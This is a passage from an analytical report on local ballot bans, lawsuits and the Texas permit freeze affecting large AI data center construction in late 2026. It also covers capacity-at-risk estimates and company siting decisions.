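The objections to voluntary pledges apply to OpenAI's compact as much as to the White House's pledge. OpenAI wrote the terms, can change them and decides whether it has met them, except where a local compact or an independent audit gives someone else a role. The compact also leaves out most of the large sites that OpenAI will use. The senators complained about Google in January that paying one's own bill is different from covering the full cost, and that complaint also applies to OpenAI's wording.

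OpenAI says its own commitments are a start and that laws should follow. It published the blueprint alongside the compact for this reason, and the Free Press Journal reports that it urged local, state and federal policymakers to set clear rules for how the industry builds. This position is reasonable because a company can change its own conduct much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and a promise would still help residents of the next town to host a campus.

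OpenAI would be more convincing if it backed particular bills, especially ones that demand more of it than it has already accepted. Laws that limit NDAs and make large users pay for the grid would mostly hold competitors to terms OpenAI already follows. The blueprint proposes conditions on tax incentives, while Hinojosa and Talarico want to end the incentives. It is also not known to propose minimum distances from homes or a local right to refuse data centers, so a legislature could adopt all of OpenAI's proposals and still leave a town like Sunbury without the authority its residents voted for.

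## Where the companies can still build

The votes of 3 November closed only a small part of the country to large data centers. Each measure applies within one community, and at least one developer is already arguing in court that its existing permits are still valid. State governments can block them across much larger areas. In Texas, Greg Abbott stopped data center permits by letter in September, then let them resume less than two weeks after losing the governorship.

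### What the local rules stop

In Ohio, a council's support gives a developer little protection, because residents can force a vote on a ban. The local news site 1808Delaware (2026) reported that the state constitution required Sunbury's council to put a proposed ban on the ballot once the county had verified enough signatures. Trenton's council refused to certify a similar petition, but the Ohio Supreme Court overruled it on 1 September, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026).

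A developer that already has permits may claim a "vested right" to finish, on the grounds that a town shouldn't approve a project, let the owner spend heavily on it and then change the rules. Prologis made this claim on 12 November, when it sued Trenton in federal court to keep the new 25-megawatt limit from applying to its 250-megawatt data center. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reported that the city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025 and kept issuing permits while a resident's appeal was pending. Construction was continuing on 16 November, according to *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026). Reports link the project to Amazon's cloud business, so it is probably the four-building campus that Rogelberg expected the vote not to affect.

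Prologis's permits help its case more than its spending does. It calls the project "substantially constructed" and says it has spent more than $42 million. But SemiAnalysis's cost figures imply that a 250-megawatt data center costs about $3 billion without servers, so $42 million would be less than 2 percent of that. Prologis may be paying for only part of the building, though, and a court could still consider $42 million a substantial loss.

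Residents don't trust the city to defend their vote. On 9 November their lawyers demanded that Trenton revoke the zoning certificate, and on 19 November the residents asked to join the lawsuit, arguing that the city and Prologis "actually share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). The city has said it will fight the suit, but the residents' suspicion is understandable because the city had tried to keep the measure off the ballot.

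In some places, projects that applied before the rules changed are still judged under the old ones. Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new data center zoning in October. Giella reported that its planning commission approved an earlier application 5 to 0 on 12 November because it had to judge the project under the old ordinance. In Pataskala, Ohio, the council denied Aligned Data Centers' project before the new ban, and the company asked a judge in September to review the denial. AIStockWire found no account of how the ban affects that case.

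Developers without permits have a harder case to make. Some have claimed in federal lawsuits that new moratoriums single them out and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In August, for example, the developers of a 100-megawatt project sued Gibraltar, Michigan, over its moratorium (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). Even a suit that fails could be expensive for a small city to defend.

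A developer can also try a neighboring community. Trenton's ban does not apply to Amazon's planned 18-building site, which lies outside the city limits. The vote blocked the city from annexing the land, but Amazon might still build there if the township and county agree and the company can get water and power. However, many other Ohio communities have their own moratoriums.

A charter ban lasts until voters remove it or a court strikes it down, while a moratorium expires unless officials renew it. Some moratoriums apply to more than new buildings. The one in Edmond, Oklahoma, also covers applications to expand or operate a data center, Greenwood reported.

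A state could overrule its towns by passing a law that sets one statewide standard. That looks unlikely in Ohio, where Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a moratorium. Ohio may instead adopt the proposed statewide ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the ban, says it has 130,000 of the roughly 410,000 signatures it needs for the November 2027 ballot. The ban would count a site's "aggregate" power demand, according to Ballotpedia, so a developer probably couldn't avoid it by dividing a campus into smaller buildings.

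### The Texas permit freeze

On 3 August, Abbott halted new data center connections to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect. Developers had to disclose their power and water use, ownership, tax breaks and effects on local communities. On 21 September, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing environmental permits for data centers until ERCOT and the state's water board had completed their audits, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

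The second halt kept companies that could not connect to the grid from getting around the first by building their own gas plants, because TCEQ issues the air permits for gas plants and diesel generators. TCEQ also issues the stormwater permits that large sites need before clearing land.

The freeze didn't stop all permitting. On 19 October the advocacy group Public Citizen identified more than a dozen data center plans that were still advancing through TCEQ, including at least six with new stormwater permits. According to *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026), TCEQ replied the next day that it had suspended those permits. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) gives another count, of 35 permitting actions. That figure seems to include steps short of a final permit, so it doesn't mean that 35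 data centers were approved.

The cause appears to have been an automated filing system that approved some construction permits without staff review. TCEQ eventually suspended 17 construction approvals and required paper applications (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Both sides were partly right, because permits did get through and the agency stopped them after the groups complained.

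TCEQ had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, and AP's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) confirmed this two days later. Abbott's office had told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information. But ERCOT had not published its findings, and Abbott's September order had also required a completed audit from the water board. Gathering information is only the first part of an audit, so the freeze ended earlier than its terms suggested. The reported restart applies to environmental permits, and the August halt on grid connections may still be in force.

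One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant at SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 megawatts.

The next governor, Gina Hinojosa, had predicted that Abbott would lift the freeze on 4 November. He lifted it on 13 November. Her moratorium would cover "any new permits". She also wants laws that would require union labor on projects, ban NDAs and make developers show that households won't pay more for power or water. Since winning, she has told CNN that she does not hate data centers but hates "the way they are taking advantage of Texas".

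| Date | What happens in Texas |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | ERCOT aims to publish its findings |
| 17 December 2026 | Utility regulators plan to discuss them |
| 12 January 2027 | The legislature convenes |
| 19 January 2027 | Hinojosa takes office |
| Mid-2027 | The regular session ends |
| 1 September 2027 | Most laws passed in the session take effect |

Under this calendar, developers have about nine weeks to obtain permits between the restart and Hinojosa's inauguration. If she then imposes a moratorium that lasts until new laws take effect, it could run for more than seven months. Mesa reported that analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect the late permits to make Democrats push Hinojosa harder, which would reduce the chance of an early deal with developers.

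Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility commission. But she can nominate new commissioners only as seats open, and the Senate has to confirm them. So Abbott's appointees could resist her for a while, although TCEQ's response to Abbott's letters suggests that the agency usually does what a governor asks.

The tax break may be easier to end than the permits. Abbott signed the 20-year sales tax exemption in 2015 and turned against it in June. A repeal bill now has the support of 23 of the 31 state senators, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Finance Committee. Repeal would make data centers more expensive in Texas but would not stop anyone from building them.

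### A campus with permits for its first phase

Developers build the largest campuses in phases, and a moratorium on new permits could stop one partway. Two Texas sites, Nexus Hubbard and Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, are already under construction. Stanciuc gives their planned sizes as 6,400 and 1,820 megawatts, but it is not clear how much of either site has permits.

If Nexus Hubbard had every permit for its first 1,600 megawatts when Hinojosa took office, it could finish that quarter of the site under a moratorium on new permits, but the moratorium would delay the other 4,800 megawatts. If the developer had spent $1 billion on land, roads and other things the whole campus shares, those shared costs would come to $625,000 per finished megawatt, instead of about $156,000 if the whole campus were built. The first phase might still make money, but lenders would worry about the later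 phases.

Less is at risk at Stargate Frontier because the whole campus is smaller than the part of Nexus Hubbard that would be waiting in this example. The companies could reduce the risk at either site by getting permits that cover several phases. One stormwater permit might cover the entire construction site, for example, but gas turbines or generators added later might need a new or amended air permit. Hinojosa would have to decide whether an amendment counts as a "new" permit. The phases would also need grid connections.

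### How much capacity is at risk

The estimates of planned capacity at risk range from 27 to 60 percent, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo, 27 percent | Share of planned US capacity in Texas | Whether any of it will lose permits |
| Cleanview, about 40 percent | Share of pending US capacity in states whose new governors promised limits | How strict those limits will be |
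| Goldman Sachs, about 45 percent | Share of planned US capacity in states likely to restrict data centers | How many projects are exempt or will comply |
| Analysts' estimate, 60 percent | Share of capacity planned for 2028 that faces a risk of delay | How likely or long the delays are |

Adding them would count the same sites several times. Suppose developers plan 200 gigawatts nationwide, with 40 due in 2028. Texas would then have 54 gigawatts, and Goldman's states would have 90, presumably including the 54 in Texas. The 2028 estimate would cover 24 gigawatts, some of them in the same states. Adding 54, 90 and 24 gives 168 gigawatts, but the sites would total between 90 and 114.

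These figures don't predict how much capacity the country will lose. If each project in the 2028 estimate had a one-in-four chance of delay, for example, about 15 percent of that year's capacity would be late. Developers also announce projects they never build, so some of the planned capacity would have been lost anyway.

Cleanview's estimate is broader than it sounds. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* that the new governors' promises range from statewide pauses to ending tax breaks in Iowa and Nevada. Florida's incoming governor, Byron Donalds, wants data centers to supply their own power. A company might still build if it lost tax breaks or had to supply its own power.

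The number of projects that opposition has disrupted gives a better idea of its immediate effect. Data Center Watch found at least 45 such projects, worth about $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Herrera. That was months before the election, so a similar number for early 2027 would not by itself show that the votes had increased disruption.

### What companies have decided since the vote

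The table lists the known siting decisions from 4 November to early December and the main projects that still lack one. No company is known to have relocated a project because of the votes.

| Company | Site | What happened | Connection with the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vantage | Oregon, Ohio | Withdrew its proposal by 5 November | Direct |
| Developer of a 300-megawatt project | Hubbard, Ohio | The mayor says the project is dead | Direct |
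| Prologis | Trenton, Ohio | Sued the city and continued building | Direct |
| Amazon | Sunbury and Trenton, Ohio | No decision known | Projects blocked or in doubt |
| Meta | Piqua, Ohio | No decision known | Project in doubt |
| OpenAI | No particular site | Said it would keep expanding | A response, but no siting decision |
| Google | Wyoming | Made power commitments for a $17 billion data center | None known |
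| SpaceX | Starbase, Texas | Received an air permit for its gas plant | Came after the freeze ended |
| SpaceX | Southaven, Mississippi | No known change to its plan for two more data centers | None known |
| Tensor IQ, Boyle Construction and Paxos | Bethlehem, Pennsylvania | Won conditional approval | None; zoning changed in October |
| CubCloud AI | Missoula, Montana | Sued the city | None; zoning changed in October |
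| Microsoft and Oracle | No particular site | No decision known | None known |

Vantage's withdrawal is the clearest case of a vote ending a project. The company said in a statement that because of the referendum, "this opportunity will not move forward as proposed". That wording does not rule out a smaller project or a different site. The Blade's *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (2026) shows that the plan had been on hold since September, so Vantage probably had less to lose than Prologis, which was already building.

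CubCloud is suing over a zoning amendment that Missoula's council passed in October, not over the November vote, although local news reported the lawsuit on 9 November (Volheim, 2026, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*). The Wilmington project in Ohio also failed before the vote.

The table probably understates the votes' effect, because a company looking for land will rarely announce which towns it has stopped considering.

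### Where else they could build

Companies can still build large projects in other states, as Google is doing in Wyoming, but the number of states open to them is shrinking. New York imposed a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in July, and the governors of New York and Oregon have promised to extend their states' moratoriums. The new governors of Michigan, New Mexico, Texas, Ohio and Georgia campaigned on stopping or pausing construction. Rike and Buchanan reported that Acton could halt state permits in Ohio by executive order in January.

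A company that moves may also lose its place in the queue for power, and land in a welcoming state is useful only if electricity is available there. Moving is therefore much easier for a project that has not yet signed agreements with a utility.

Oracle has cited its developments in other countries as part of its answer to delays. Foreign sites would help most with work that does not have to stay in the US. They also face problems with power, permits and local opposition, and Congress is negotiating three export-control bills that could make it harder to send advanced chips to some places.

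Building on federal land could let a company avoid some local zoning disputes. OpenAI's Pike County campus will be partly on a former federal site, but it still needs new transmission lines and gas plants. That equipment would need permits even if the data center were on federal land, and neighbors could still object.

A company can avoid waiting for the grid by building its own power plant. SpaceX is trying this at Starbase, and Donalds would encourage it in Florida. The plant still needs an air permit, which Hinojosa could delay in Texas. SpaceX's turbines outside Memphis have already led to lawsuits over pollution and noise. The largest sites are also hard to power this way. Supplying Nexus Hubbard at full size would take about 300 turbines like those planned for Starbase, though a plant that big would probably use larger ones.

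For the next year or two, expanding existing sites looks like the best option, especially for established builders, which already have land and some electrical equipment. A large amount of capacity is due to open in 2027 whatever the new governors do. But expansion often needs new permits and more power from the utility, and some local rules, including Edmond's moratorium, also apply to it.
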